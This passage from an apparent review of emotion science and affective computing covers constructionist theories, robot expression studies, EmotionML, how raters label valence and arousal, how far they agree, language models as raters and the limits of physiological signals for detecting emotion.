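Constructionists such as Russell and Lisa Feldman Barrett, the best-known of them, reject the idea that emotions are fixed kinds. For Barrett, "anger" is a category like "vehicle". People have good reasons to group its members, which do similar jobs but need not share a mechanism or outward sign. A person builds an instance of anger from core affect, the situation and what they have learned about anger, so one instance may involve shouting and another a cold silence. A meta-analysis of heart, skin and breathing measurements found wide variation within each emotion, which fits this account. In *A Century of Ideas About Emotion in Psychology*, Gendron and Barrett (2009) argue that researchers came to see their field as a contest between basic-emotion and appraisal theories, and that this shaped the questions they asked and how they interpreted their results.

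In a 2007 published debate with Barrett, Panksepp argued that stimulating the same deep brain regions produces the same organised behaviour across species, even in animals that have lost their cortex. Rats have no word for anger, he reasoned, so a learned concept can't make them attack. Barrett and her colleagues replied that these regions control actions, which do not match emotions one to one. An animal in danger may freeze, run or bite, each produced by a different circuit, so they argued that calling one of these circuits the fear system adds a human category to the data.

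Plutchik describes an experiment in which monkeys were the judges of emotion. The physiologist José Delgado stimulated a point near the tip of one monkey's temporal lobe. The monkey opened its mouth, turned its head and scratched its face, which looked aggressive to the human observer, but the rest of the colony took no notice. When he stimulated the central grey area, deep in the brain, the other monkeys withdrew, grimaced and behaved submissively. They evidently recognised a threat without any emotion words, while a human judging by appearances would have mistaken the first response for aggression.

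Panksepp seems right that mammals have separate systems for attacking and fleeing, but it is a much bigger inference that the attack system also produces the anger of someone who reads a tax letter and attacks nobody. Whether anger is a natural kind affects what counts as an error in emotion recognition. If it is, a recogniser that outputs "anger" can be wrong even when every annotator agrees with it. If Barrett is right that it is not, the annotators' shared judgement is the best standard available to an outside observer, and a system trained in one culture may fail in another that divides up emotions differently.

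### Words or sliders for a robot's feelings

*Emotional Expression in Low-Degrees-of-Freedom Robots* (Rogel, Yadollahi and Laban, 2026) compared emotion labels with ratings of valence and arousal. The study used Reachy Mini, a small desktop robot that can move its head, turn on its base and wave two antennae, but has no facial expressions. A hundred people each watched ten clips of about ten seconds, with sound, in which the robot acted out an emotion. For each clip, they picked an emotion from a wheel of labels, then rated valence and arousal on sliders from 0 to 100.

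People chose the exact word the designers intended 30.5% of the time. The rate was 81.8% for anger, 1% for love and 0% for disgust. To compare words with sliders, Rogel and colleagues reduced both to the four quadrants of the valence-arousal plane. They counted a word as correct if it was in the same quadrant as the intended emotion, and the slider ratings as correct if both were on the correct side of the midpoint.

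| Intended emotion | Right quadrant from the word | Right quadrant from the sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 98.0% | 17.0% |
| Interest | 73.5% | 6.0% |
| Anger | 92.9% | 71.0% |
| Amusement | 64.6% | 90.0% |
| Joy | 28.3% | 74.0% |
| Disgust | 12.2% | 31.0% |
| All ten emotions | 47.9% | 34.6% |

Words did better than sliders overall, but not for every emotion. The sliders' advantage was clearest for joy. Most people rated it as pleasant and energetic, but few of them chose a word from the correct quadrant.

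Much of the sliders' failure comes from arousal. On average, people put the slider on the high side 83% of the time for the five emotions meant to have high arousal, and still did so 71% of the time for the five meant to have low arousal. For the sad robot, 76% of viewers chose the correct side for valence, but only 19% did for arousal. This is probably due in large part to the slider's labels, "passive" and "intense", because strong sadness is intense. A viewer who chose the word "sadness" automatically got credit for low arousal, whatever the robot had looked like.

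Some of the intended positions are also debatable. The designers placed interest among the low-arousal emotions, but a viewer who sees an interested robot as lively is not obviously wrong. The sliders might have worked better with an arousal scale from sleepy to energetic and without the cut at the midpoint. The word format also had a problem. People chose "none" or "other" in only 16 of 1,000 trials, yet many commented afterwards that they had needed to pick a best fit. Since the robot felt nothing, the study measures how well people identify a designer's intention, which is closer to perceived emotion than to felt emotion.

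### A file format without a fixed list

*Emotion Markup Language (EmotionML) 1.0* (Baggia, Pelachaud and colleagues, 2014) is a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for representing emotion in software without committing to one theory. The format is for annotating recordings, passing on the output of recognisers, and telling a robot or synthetic voice what to express. One description of an emotion can contain categories, dimensions, appraisals and action tendencies (urges such as approaching or avoiding).

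In a draft of the standard *Emotion Markup Language (EmotionML) 1.0*, Baggia, Burkhardt and colleagues (2011) wrote that any attempt to standardise emotions with a fixed set of descriptors was "doomed to failure", because scientists could not agree on how many emotions matter or what to call them. The right list also depends on the application. They thought the typical mistake was to model emotion as a few intense states, such as anger, fear, joy and sadness, without checking whether the application would encounter them.

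Each EmotionML file names the vocabulary it uses. *Vocabularies for EmotionML* (Ashimura, Baggia and colleagues, 2014) supplies a starting set, which includes Ekman's six emotions, 17 everyday emotion words from the Belfast group, the four dimensions of Fontaine and colleagues, and several lists of appraisals. The set leaves out Plutchik's eight emotions, but anyone can define a new vocabulary.

The airline passenger's entry could rate anger at 0.8, pleasure at 0.18 and arousal at 0.82 on scales from 0 to 1. It could also record the appraisal that another person caused the event, and an urge to remove an obstacle. The program that raises the alarm would use the dimensions, and the one that routes the call would use the category and the appraisal. The drawback is that two programs can exchange files without error and still have incompatible labels. For example, a system limited to Ekman's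 six emotions could not interpret the label "trust".

### Open-vocabulary description

Recent multimodal language models, which process video, sound and text together, can describe emotions without a fixed list of labels. For example, a model might describe a speaker as exasperated but slightly amused, citing a sigh and a half-smile. In 2024 Zheng Lian and colleagues defined this as a task called open-vocabulary emotion recognition, in which a system may return any number of labels in any words. The task suits emotions such as confusion and concern, for which MSP-Podcast's annotators had to type their own labels. It also doesn't require assuming that emotions come in fixed kinds, so a constructionist can accept it.

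Free wording makes scoring harder. Suppose annotators describe a clip as "annoyed" and "worried", and a model returns "irritated", "worried" and "tired". If only identical words count, one of the model's three labels is right, and it matches one of the annotators' two. If "irritated" counts as "annoyed", two of its three are right and it matches both. Evaluators therefore have to group synonyms before they count, which they can do with a language model or an emotion wheel. Grouping by the petals of Plutchik's wheel would put "annoyance", "anger" and "rage" together, so a model that called a mildly annoyed speaker enraged would be scored as correct.

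A fluent description can also include details that the recording doesn't support. Given a recording of a woman in a hospital corridor, a model may write that she is afraid for a relative, because that is a common story, when she is a nurse at the end of a shift. A valence score for her could also be wrong, but it can't include made-up details about her situation.

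## How the labels are made and how far raters agree

Before a network can score a recording for valence, people have to rate many other recordings of voices and faces. The case for using valence and arousal as targets assumes that people can do this consistently. How consistent the ratings are depends a good deal on how researchers collect and compare them.

### Cartoons, grids, sliders and joysticks

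Many datasets use the Self-Assessment Manikin (SAM), which shows rows of cartoon figures. In the valence row the figure goes from frowning to smiling, and in the arousal row from drowsy to wide-eyed with a burst in its chest. Raters therefore don't have to interpret words such as "activated". Busso and colleagues used SAM with a 7-point scale for MSP-Podcast, and *EMOVOME* (2024), a dataset of voice messages, used a 5-point scale. SAM's designers meant people to rate their own feelings, but in both datasets listeners used it to rate someone else's voice.

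The Affect Grid, which Russell published with Anna Weiss and Gerald Mendelsohn in 1989, is a square of 9 by 9 boxes. Valence runs from left to right and arousal from bottom to top, and the corners are labeled stress, excitement, depression and relaxation. One mark gives both scores, so the grid suits studies that interrupt people many times a day. But people have to judge two things at once, and a corner word may attract someone who would have given milder answers on separate scales.

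Sliders allow finer answers, but the words at their ends matter, as the desktop robot study showed with "passive" and "intense". *Investigating Affect Mining Techniques for Annotation Sample Selection* (2025), which describes a corpus of Finnish speech, used sliders from −1 to 1 and let raters hear each sample at most twice.

All of these instruments give one rating per clip. To collect continuous ratings for *MSP-Conversation*, Martinez-Lucas, Mote and colleagues (2026) had student raters move a joystick while listening to conversations from the same podcasts as MSP-Podcast. They rated one dimension at a time, whereas FEELTRACE users moved a pointer around the whole plane. The joystick stops at the ends of the scale and springs back to neutral when released, so raters can feel their position. However, if a rater loosens their grip because their hand is tired, the emotion could be recorded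 as neutral.

### From several raters to one label

Suppose five listeners hear a six-second turn in which a podcast guest shouts, and rate its arousal 5, 6, 6, 5 and 7. The label in MSP-Podcast would be the mean, 5.8. The listeners hear the turn without the conversation around it.

Turning joystick ratings into labels takes more steps. Martinez-Lucas and colleagues' software recorded the joystick's position about 33 times a second at irregular intervals, so they first reduced each trace to ten values a second. They then moved the traces three seconds earlier, because raters need time to hear the speech, form an impression and move the joystick. They filled the gap this left at the end by repeating the last value, and averaged the traces of at least six raters.

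The shift matters a lot for short turns. Suppose the guest shouts from 40 to 46 seconds, and the raters hold the joystick at 0 for calm speech and at 50 (out of 100) for the shouting. With a delay of three seconds, the traces still show 0 between 40 and 43 seconds. Without a correction, the turn would average 25, and the first three seconds of calm speech after it would get 50.

Researchers do not agree on the right delay. In a talk on an earlier version of the corpus, Martinez Lucas (2020) reported trying delays from 2.8 to 5.6 seconds. *Emotions as Ambiguity-aware Ordinal Representations* (Wu, Barthet and colleagues, 2025) uses four seconds for RECOLA, the set of French conversations. Any fixed delay is an approximation, since people probably react faster to a sudden shout than to a voice that slowly becomes unpleasant.

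Researchers also decide whose ratings count. *AVEC 2016* (2016) describes how RECOLA's six raters produced a value every 40 milliseconds, and how the organisers adjusted the ratings using each rater's reliability before averaging them. In 2021, Busso and colleagues noticed that some of their online workers, possibly bots, were labelling every clip in a batch "happy". They removed 430 workers and their 44,968 annotations, and switched to students, who got weekly reports on how well they agreed with each other.

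### How far raters agree

Most datasets report agreement as a single number, but they use different statistics. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between individual ratings with the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Cohen's kappa does the same for pairs of raters choosing between classes. Cronbach's alpha instead measures how reliable the raters are as a group, so it rises when more raters take part. *AMIGOS* (2017), a dataset of people filmed while watching videos, uses Cronbach's alpha for its outside raters.

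| Dataset | Statistic | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP-Podcast, final release | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.508 | 0.441 |
| MSP-Conversation | Cronbach's alpha | 0.849 | 0.758 |
| EMOVOME | Cohen's kappa, range over pairs | 0.614 to 0.754 | 0.075 to 0.407 |
| Finnish corpus | Rank correlation of each rater with the average | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| AMIGOS, outside raters | Cronbach's alpha | 0.98 | 0.96 |

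The table makes MSP-Conversation look far more reliable than MSP-Podcast, but most of the difference comes from the statistic. If r is the reliability of one rater, the average of k raters has a reliability of

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Averaging five raters raises MSP-Podcast's reliability from 0.508 to 0.84 for valence and from 0.441 to 0.80 for arousal. MSP-Conversation's figures for six raters together imply that a single rater has a reliability of about 0.48 for valence and 0.34 for arousal. This assumes the usual formula for Cronbach's alpha, which counts raters. The MSP-Conversation paper describes a formula that counts the samples in a recording instead, and in that case the valence figure of 0.849 would mean almost no agreement.

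The Finnish figures also need some care, because if the average includes the rater's own answers, five raters who answered at random would still each correlate with it at about 0.45. The figures are nonetheless high, which is unusual because raters usually agree less about arousal than about valence. EMOVOME's raters agreed poorly about arousal, perhaps because the dataset defines it as how strongly the speaker feels the emotion, which is hard to hear in a short message.

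Agreement in MSP-Podcast used to be lower. *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022) reports 0.33 for valence and 0.27 for arousal in an earlier release. Replacing the unreliable workers explains part of the rise. Another part may come from the training that Busso and colleagues gave to students who disagreed with the other raters. The students rated a clip again and then saw everyone else's answers. This probably corrected misunderstandings, but it also taught them to rate like their colleagues, which raises agreement even if the colleagues are wrong.

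Changing the labeling method lowers agreement much more. Martinez-Lucas and colleagues compared the two labels for each of the 12,555 speaking turns that MSP-Podcast and MSP-Conversation share. The labels correlated at only 0.461 for valence and 0.530 for arousal, although they are reliable enough to allow a correlation of about 0.8. Context is a likely reason, especially for valence. "I can't believe you did that" may sound like an accusation on its own, but like delight to someone who has just heard about the surprise party.

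### The best score a model can get

Errors in the labels limit a model's score, because even a model that knew the ideal rating of every clip could not predict the errors. Its correlation with the labels would be the square root of their reliability, and its CCC could not exceed that. Busso and colleagues report agreement separately for their three test sets, so the limit can be estimated for each, assuming five raters whose errors are independent:

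| Test set | Limit, valence | Limit, arousal | Baseline CCC, valence | Baseline CCC, arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: emotional turns found by models | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.722 | 0.724 |
| 2: no search for emotional turns | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.549 | 0.547 |
| 3: equal numbers of each emotion | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.632 | 0.632 |

Less reliable labels alone would lower both baseline scores from about 0.72 on the first set to about 0.60 on the second, around 70% of the actual drop. Nearly half of the second set's turns are neutral, and raters have few differences to agree about when clips hardly differ, so the lower reliability doesn't mean the raters were careless. On the third set, the limit that label reliability puts on scores is high, yet the baseline still does worse than on the first, so unreliable labels can't be the cause there.

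By the same calculation, a new listener's ratings on the first test set should correlate with the average of five others at about 0.71 for valence and 0.62 for arousal. The baseline network therefore already predicts the average rating about as well as another person would for valence, and better for arousal. It can do better than a person because it learned to predict averages, while a single listener's ratings reflect personal quirks.

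However, the limit applies only to predicting the raters' average. If all the raters hear a naturally deep voice as angry, they agree, and their shared mistake counts as reliable information. A model can get a better score by learning that mistake.

### Raters who use the scale differently

Much apparent disagreement comes from how people use numbers. Suppose one rater gives three clips 2, 4 and 6 for arousal, and another gives the same clips 5, 6 and 7. The two agree completely about the order, and their ratings have a correlation of 1. But the CCC also penalises the difference in their means (4 and 6) and in their variances (2.67 and 0.67):

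CCC = 2 × 1.33 / (2.67 + 0.67 + 4) = 0.36

If both people rate every clip, averaging gives labels of 3.5, 5 and 6.5, which keep the clips in the order both raters gave them. In a large corpus, though, different people rate different clips. If only the second rater hears the first clip and only the first rater hears the second, the clips get labels of 5 and 4, which reverses the order both raters would give them.

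One remedy is to subtract each rater's mean and divide by their standard deviation, which makes the two sets of ratings identical. Similar normalisation significantly raised agreement in the Finnish corpus, where five people rated 2,000 samples and only one person rated each of the other 10,000. But if one rater happened to get unusually lively clips, subtracting the mean would remove a real difference.

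The same rater may also use the scale differently over the course of a day. Martinez-Lucas, Salman and colleagues (2025), in *Affective Priming in Emotional Annotations and its Effect on Speech Emotion Recognition*, explain that raters judge each clip against the ones they have just heard. For example, an ordinary voice may seem calm after a shouting match and lively after a meditation podcast.

### Rankings instead of ratings

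If people are better at comparing than at measuring, it may be better to ask raters for comparisons, as Georgios Yannakakis, Roddy Cowie and Carlos Busso have argued since 2017. Cowie had helped build FEELTRACE and Busso leads the MSP-Podcast project, so both had spent years collecting conventional ratings. *The Ambiguous World of Emotion Representation* (2019) summarises their conclusion that ranked labels are more valid and reliable and lead to better models. A rater might hear two clips and say which is more positive, or researchers can derive the order from existing ratings.

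A network can learn from such pairs by giving each clip a score s. In one standard method, the probability that clip i ranks above clip j is

P(i above j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

With scores of 2 and 1, for example, the probability is 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would fit the comparisons equally well. The two raters who disagreed about numbers would give this network the same training data.

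Wu, Yannakakis and colleagues tested a related idea on RECOLA. One network learned the average and spread of the ratings at each moment, and two others learned how the ratings were changing. The team scored each network on CCC and on a measure that is 1 if two traces always move in the same direction and −1 if they never do.

| What the network learned | Arousal CCC | Arousal direction | Valence CCC | Valence direction |
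|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level of the ratings | 0.759 | 0.430 | 0.471 | 0.130 |
| Change in each rater's trace | 0.604 | 0.482 | 0.197 | 0.221 |
| Change in the group's average and spread | 0.726 | 0.506 | 0.397 | 0.219 |

Learning changes in the ratings improved the direction of the predictions but lowered their CCC. For arousal, the share of steps predicted in the right direction rose modestly, from about 72% to 75%. Wu and colleagues also seem to have scored each network against the kind of label it was trained on, so the results are less comparable than they look. The method did better on a set of game videos, where viewers turned a mouse wheel up or down to show how engaged they were. The wheel had no limits, so the viewers' levels drifted apart over time. Learning the group's changes raised the CCC from 0.055 to 0.250, which is still weak.

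The main drawback of rankings is that they don't give the absolute level of an emotion. If an airline passenger goes from furious to slightly less furious, a system that predicts only change would report an improvement, but the supervisor needs to know that he is still furious. Wu and colleagues accept that their method suits such uses less well, and suggest combining levels with changes. Comparisons are also expensive to collect. The 267,905 turns in MSP-Podcast form about 36 billion pairs, so researchers can collect comparisons for only a tiny sample.

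### Predicting the spread

A second proposal is to keep the ratings but not reduce them to an average. The system would also learn how much listeners disagree, perhaps by predicting a mean and a standard deviation, or a whole distribution. A supervisor could then ignore an alarm if the system predicts that listeners would disagree about it.

The spread of raters' scores is much harder to predict than their average. In the RECOLA experiment, the network that learned levels reached a CCC of 0.466 for the spread of arousal ratings and 0.225 for valence, compared with 0.759 and 0.471 for the averages. This is partly because a few raters give a poor estimate of spread. With five raters and normally distributed ratings, the standard deviation has a typical error of about 35%.

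The meaning of the spread is also unclear. The raters who gave 2, 4, 6 and 5, 6, 7 are three points apart on the first clip and one point apart on the third, though they rank the clips in the same order. A network trained on their spread would learn that the first clip is more ambiguous, when the only cause is how they use the scale. Wu and colleagues point out that raters' scores can also be far apart and still rise and fall together.

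A third approach is to model individual raters. *More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025) trains on 1,998 MSP-Podcast raters who each rated at least 30 clips, so that it can match raters in a new dataset to known raters who rate similarly. This keeps each rater's habits separate, but it needs many ratings per person, and the 30-clip minimum excluded most of the 12,913 raters in the training set.

### Speakers and listeners

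Better ways of combining observers' ratings can't close the gap between those ratings and the person's own. In the MuSE monologues, El-Tawil and colleagues found almost no agreement between speakers and listeners about arousal. Speakers and listeners agreed somewhat about valence (a CCC of 0.30), but averaging the listeners' ratings over each monologue raised the CCC only to 0.35.

Models trained on listeners' ratings predicted self-reports better in the acted conversations of IEMOCAP, where speakers and listeners agreed more, than in MuSE. The audio model that failed to predict speakers' arousal in MuSE reached a CCC of 0.61 against the ratings of IEMOCAP's listeners and a slightly lower 0.53 against those of its speakers.

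To see whether training on self-reports would help, El-Tawil and colleagues continued training their models on IEMOCAP's 2,411 self-rated segments and tested them again on MuSE. One text model improved slightly, from 0.32 to 0.34 for valence and from 0.08 to 0.13 for arousal. The audio model got much worse at valence, falling from 0.26 to 0.04, probably because training on acted voices transfers poorly to natural ones. The experiment is weak evidence of what self-reports could do with better data, since the researchers knew of no other audio datasets with self-reported valence and arousal. They also did not test whether a model trained only on self-reports can predict the emotion listeners hear.

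### A result that depends on the measure

The choice of measure can also change a scientific conclusion. *Robust to Which Measure?* (Springer Nature Research Communities, 2026) describes Ryan Sangbaek Kim's study of 351,734 stories that people wrote about their relationships, which tested whether structurally more complex stories are also more emotional. Kim first measured emotion as the absolute value of each story's net valence, and its correlation with complexity was −0.061.

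Pleasant and unpleasant sentences cancel out in net valence, just as mixed feelings can in a single rating. A story whose four sentences score 0.8, 0.6, −0.8 and −0.6 has a net valence of 0, the same as a story of four neutral sentences. The mean of the scores' absolute values is 0.7, and their root mean square is 0.71. When Kim used these two measures, the correlations became 0.186 and 0.220.

The direction of the result therefore depended on the measure, but the effect was small throughout. Complexity explained 0.4% of the variance in emotion on the first measure and 4.8% on the last, which still supports the cautious conclusion that the two have little to do with each other. In another article for Springer Nature Research Communities, Kim reports a correlation of 0.009 between complexity and a direct score for emotional intensity, and calls it statistically indistinguishable from zero.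 With this many stories, the correlation is in fact about five standard errors from zero, though it is far too small to matter.

### Language models as raters

Language models can now rate thousands of clips or texts cheaply, and they rate valence well. *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025) compared GPT-4o with people on a set of photographs. The model's ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.89 for valence and 0.81 for arousal.

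Arousal is usually harder to predict than valence. In *Visual Affect Analysis*, Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models to predict how the average person would feel about a picture. On a set of AI-generated pictures, their best model, Gemini 3 Flash, matched people's valence ratings almost as well as one half of the human raters matched the other half. For arousal, its correlation with people's ratings was 0.39, compared with 0.69 between the two halves. On the International Affective Picture System, the arousal correlations were 0.58 and 0.85. The models also tended to exaggerate, and on that set their arousal ratings were off by an average of about two points on a nine-point scale. Newer models generally did better than older ones, so the gap may have narrowed since.

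*REGARD* (2026), a study of how language models write about different regions, used two models as judges of valence and arousal and checked them against three human ratings for each of 300 texts. The judges' average correlated with the human average at 0.845 for valence and 0.565 for arousal. The human raters agreed poorly about arousal (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.284), so the highest possible correlation was about 0.74, compared with 0.88 for valence. The judges reached 96% of the limit for valence and 77% for arousal.

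The two judges often disagreed about the arousal of a single text (correlation 0.461), but their rankings of 19 models by the average arousal of the models' writing correlated at 0.93. Averaging over many texts reduces random errors, so model-made labels are more useful for comparing large groups of texts than for labelling one message. Averaging does not remove errors that the judges share. In *A Hybrid Framework for Song Lyric Annotation Based on Human-LLM Alignment* (2026), language models agreed with each other about song lyrics (up to 0.69 for valence) more than they agreed with people. Agreement among three models is therefore weaker evidence for a label than agreement among three people.

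Model-made labels also reproduce the spread of human ratings poorly. GPT-4o's answers varied less than people's, and when Nowicki and colleagues gave two models the age, sex, country and mood of each human rater, the predictions improved for some scales and got worse for others. Language models don't reliably predict speakers' ratings of their own emotions either. Without further training, the model that El-Tawil and colleagues ran on the MuSE monologues reached a CCC with the speakers' own ratings of 0.34 for valence and 0.04 for arousal.

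## Skin, heart and brain signals

Body sensors might close the gap between what speakers feel and what listeners hear, because they measure the person who has the feeling. Few people can control how much their palms sweat, so developers often present such signals as a more direct measure of felt valence and arousal than the voice or face. But a system trained on one group can work on other people only if their bodies react to changes in valence and arousal in similar ways.

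Body signals can also help test the theory, because measuring them involves no emotion words. If Posner, Russell and Peterson are right that affective states come from two independent systems in the nervous system, the signals should show a separate trace of each. But researchers still have to compare the signals with people's ratings, which do depend on words.

### What the sensors record

| Signal | What the sensor records | What else changes it |
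|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | How easily the skin carries a weak current, which rises with sweating | Heat, hydration, time of day |
| Heart rate | The time between beats | Posture, movement |
| Pupil size | The width of the pupil, from a camera | Brightness |
| Facial muscle activity | Electrical activity in the muscles that draw the brows together or lift the corners of the mouth | Talking, polite smiles |
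| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Electrical activity of the brain, through electrodes on the scalp | Skull shape, electrode contact, blinking |

Skin conductance, heart rate and pupil size depend on the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the organs without conscious control. Its sympathetic branch prepares the body for effort or danger, and its parasympathetic branch calms it. Only the sympathetic branch controls the sweat glands, so skin conductance is a fairly specific measure of one kind of bodily arousal. Both branches affect the heart, so it can speed up because the sympathetic branch became more active or because the parasympathetic branch became less active.

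EEG is harder to interpret. Software usually splits the signal into frequency bands, from theta (4 to 8 cycles a second) to gamma (above 30), and measures the power of each band at each electrode. No band alone measures valence or arousal, so a network has to learn the connection from labelled examples.

### Looking at pictures

In *Looking at pictures*, a classic study by Lang, Greenwald and colleagues (1993), participants viewed each colour photograph for six seconds while sensors recorded their heart rate, skin conductance and the activity of two facial muscles. Facial muscle activity varied with participants' valence ratings, and skin conductance varied with their arousal ratings. The textbook chapter *Physiological Measures of Emotion* describes two factors from a factor analysis of these data. The first combined pleasantness ratings with less frowning, more smiling and a faster heart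 rate, and the second combined arousal ratings with interest, longer viewing and higher skin conductance.

The pattern matched one the same laboratory had found in 1989. Lang and colleagues reported that 11 pictures used in both studies produced reliable ratings and facial responses, but somewhat less reliable skin and heart responses.

Skin conductance may follow the strength of a feeling rather than arousal. In an experiment published in 1984, skin conductance responses were largest when people rated their experience as either very pleasant or very unpleasant. Strength of feeling and arousal are hard to tell apart in a set of pictures where the two rise together. *Effects of Picture Content and Intensity on Affective Physiological Response* reports that skin conductance and frowning increased with the intensity of the pictures, but that the kind of object or event shown also had its own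 effect.

A link that is clear in a group can also be too weak to read one person. Suppose that each viewer's skin response to a picture correlates at only 0.2 with how arousing the picture is, and that the rest of the response is unrelated from one viewer to the next. Arousal then accounts for 4% of the variance in one person's responses. If researchers average the responses of 50 viewers, the unrelated part shrinks to a fiftieth of its variance, and the correlation becomes

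√(0.04 / (0.04 + 0.96/50)) = 0.82

The correlation of 0.82 is useful to a psychologist studying whether skin conductance is related to arousal, but a smartwatch measures only one wearer, so the relevant correlation is 0.2.

### Trial by trial

Cuve, Harper and colleagues (2023), in *Coherence and divergence in autonomic-subjective affective space*, looked for links between bodily signals and reported feelings in single responses. They showed 51 people 56 pictures from the International Affective Picture System and recorded pupil size, skin conductance and heart rate. After each picture, people rated how it had made them feel, from extremely negative to extremely positive and from very calm to very agitated.

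| Signal | Link with felt arousal | Link with felt valence |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil size | Wider with more arousal, especially during pleasant feelings | None of its own |
| Skin conductance | Larger responses with more arousal, especially during unpleasant feelings | Larger responses to unpleasant pictures |
| Heart rate | Slower with more arousal | Slower during unpleasant feelings |

The skin's links with arousal and valence both disappeared when the researchers put the two ratings into one model, so they could not tell which one the skin response was following. For heart rate, only the link with valence remained, which is consistent with the older picture studies. All these links were modest and varied widely between people. For some viewers, the pupil followed arousal more closely during unpleasant feelings, the reverse of the group's pattern.

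The signals did not agree well with one another either. Pupil size and skin conductance each followed felt arousal, but neither predicted the other from trial to trial. Studies that measure "arousal" by pupil size may therefore capture something partly different from studies that use skin conductance.

Cuve and colleagues then combined the ratings and signals in one analysis, similar to principal components, and found two dimensions. The first explained 29% of the variance and included both the ratings and the signals. Valence and arousal ratings correlated with it in opposite directions (−0.73 and 0.77), because the unpleasant pictures were also the agitating ones. The second explained 25% and was almost entirely bodily and unrelated to what people said they felt. The researchers think it may be the orienting response, the body's reaction to anything new or important.

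The part of the bodily response that matched people's feelings varied along a single dimension, from pleasant and calm to unpleasant and agitated, so the two dimensions found were not valence and arousal. This result is weak evidence against separate systems, because that single dimension might have split in two if more of the pictures had been exciting and pleasant. It is better evidence that much of the body's response to emotional pictures has little to do with felt valence or arousal.

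Facial muscle measures give more consistent results. Zaehringer, Jennen-Steinmetz and colleagues (2020), in *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, combined 78 studies in which people tried to reduce an unpleasant emotion. The effects on heart, skin and other autonomic measures were small and varied widely between studies, while the effects on frowning and on the eyeblink that follows a sudden noise were medium-sized and consistent. However, participants in some of these studies were told to hide their feelings, and they may have relaxed their brows whether or not the feelings changed.

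### No bodily pattern for each emotion

*Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018), the largest review of autonomic responses, tested whether each emotion category has its own bodily "fingerprint". If so, anger should produce a recognisable combination of changes in heart, skin and breathing, and fear a different one. The review analysed 202 laboratory studies that induced emotions such as anger, fear or happiness in healthy adults.

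During emotions, 59% of the autonomic measures increased, but the pattern of changes did not clearly distinguish one emotion from another. Responses also varied a lot within each emotion, and the method of inducing it, such as a film or an imagined scene, explained little of the variation. Siegel and colleagues, who include Lisa Feldman Barrett, take this as support for Barrett's constructionist account, since the body has to supply the energy for whatever an angry person does.

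This is good evidence against recognising emotion categories from autonomic signals alone. Siegel and colleagues deliberately left pleasure and arousal for a separate report, along with facial muscles, and left the brain to other reviews, so their results can't be cited for or against the valence–arousal plane. People sometimes take the results as support for valence and arousal, reasoning that if the body doesn't distinguish categories, it must distinguish dimensions, but it might distinguish neither.

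### Heart patterns in daily life

Hoemann, Khan and colleagues (2020), in *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience*, tested the valence-arousal plane. Their participants, mostly students in Boston, wore sensors eight hours a day for about 14 days. Whenever the time between heartbeats changed sharply, by about a sixth of a second within eight seconds, and the wearer had not moved or shifted posture in the previous 30 seconds, a phone prompted them to rate valence and arousal on sliders and describe the feeling in their own words.

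The researchers described each event by the change in six measures of the heart, including its rate, the volume of blood per beat and the force of contraction. An algorithm then grouped events with similar changes, separately for each of the 46 people with enough clean data and without using the ratings or the words. It found 3 to 8 groups per person, 219 in total.

If heart activity reflects valence and arousal, these groups should differ in at least one of them. Valence differed between groups in only 2 of the 46 people, and arousal in 4. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce an average of 2.3 such people for each measure, and 4 or more about one time in five. Within a single group, valence ratings spanned an average of 46 points out of 100, and arousal ratings 47. The most common pattern across people, a slower heart that pumped more blood, occurred alongside "happy", "calm",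 "annoyed" and "bored". The groups differed more in posture than in feeling, even though people were prompted only after they had been still.

The study's limits favour a more cautious reading. It used only cardiovascular measures and left out skin conductance, the autonomic signal that the picture studies linked to arousal. It sampled only moments when the heart rate had changed, so it could not compare them with moments without such a change. Most of the reported feelings were mild. The algorithm grouped events by the largest differences in heart activity, so the test would have missed a smaller change that followed arousal within each group.

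Even so, the result is a serious problem for any watch that detects a jump in heart rate, checks that the wearer is sitting still and then reports their valence. The study used almost exactly this method, with better heart measurements than most watches can provide.

### Singing, speaking and mental arithmetic

More encouraging results come from tasks that put people under stress. In *Detection of arousal and valence from facial expressions and physiological responses*, Bruin, Stuldreher and colleagues (2024) recorded video, heart activity and skin conductance from 51 people and analysed data from 49 of them. Participants answered test questions against a countdown, waited to sing, gave a view on a moral dilemma that an expert would supposedly review, and watched a frightening film with bursts of noise. The first three tasks each had a calm version for comparison. After each part, participants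 rated their own valence and arousal from 0 to 10, and a simple model predicted whether each rating was above or below 5.

| Data for training and testing | Arousal, body and video | Arousal, body only | Valence, body and video | Valence, body only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting to sing | 84% | 70%* | 79% | 78% |
| Timed test questions | 81% | 52%* | 78% | 73% |
| Stressful versions of all three tasks | 70% | 55%* | 63% | 54%* |
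| Everything | 64% | 62% | 60% | 55% |

The asterisks mark scores that were no better than those of models trained on shuffled labels. The 70% score for one task has an asterisk and the 62% score for all tasks does not, because one task gives only one recording per person, and a model can score 70% by luck on so few recordings.

Models did better within one situation than across several. Body signals alone reached 62% for arousal and 55% for valence on the full data, where guessing gives about 50%. Bruin and colleagues found no clear difference in how useful the body was for arousal and valence, though they had expected it to be more useful for arousal. They chose the features and settings using the same 44 people whose scores they report, so the figures are probably a little high.

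Three selection psychologists who rated muted ten-second clips from the same recordings did no better than chance on arousal and barely better on valence. The comparison favours the models, which used whole recordings of a minute or more. But the labels were the participants' own ratings, and the models predicted them without any observer's judgement.

### How a system scores 99%

These scores look low compared with many in the EEG literature. *A Brain Wave Encodes a Thousand Tokens* (2025) reports scores of 99.84% for classifying valence as high or low and 99.83% for arousal on DEAP, a set of recordings from people watching music videos. Each person's recordings appeared in both the training and the test data. Readers need to know how researchers divided the recordings to judge such a result.

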